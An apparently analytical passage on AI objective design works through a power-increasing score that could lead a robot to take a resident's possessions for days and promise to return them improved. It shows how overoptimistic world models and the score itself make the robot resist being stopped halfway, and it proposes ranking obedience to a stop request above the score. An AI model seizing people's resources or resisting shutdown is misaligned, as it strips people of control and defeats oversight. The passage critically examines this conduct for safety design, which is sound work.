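### Gathering resources in order to hand them over

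A robot that increases people's power may first have to take some of it away. Suppose it could borrow everything a resident owns, leaving them with no choices for a while, and then return it in an improved form that raises their power from 2 bits to 3 for good. With ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1, the plan improves the score if the resident is without options for *n* days and

$$\gamma_r^{\,n}>\frac{6}{7}$$

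A robot with γ = 0.9 accepts at most one day of this, one with γ = 0.99 at most 15 days, and one with γ = 0.999 at most 154. Raising η makes the robot more averse to uneven power over time, so with η = 2 and γ = 0.99, the limit drops from 15 days to 4.

The calculation assumes that the handover will happen. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and so lead to wishful thinking. A robot that overestimates how well its plan will go has a reason to take more and keep it longer, and until the day of the promised handover, the resident cannot tell an overoptimistic plan from one that is working.

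Stopping the robot halfway is also difficult. If the resident objects on the tenth day of a 15-day plan, only five days without options remain, so finishing scores even higher than starting did. A designer could address this by limiting Heitzig and Potham's score to a fixed range and placing it last in Nayebi's ranking. The robot would then have to propose the plan and wait for an answer, and stopping when told would count for more than any power it expected to give people.
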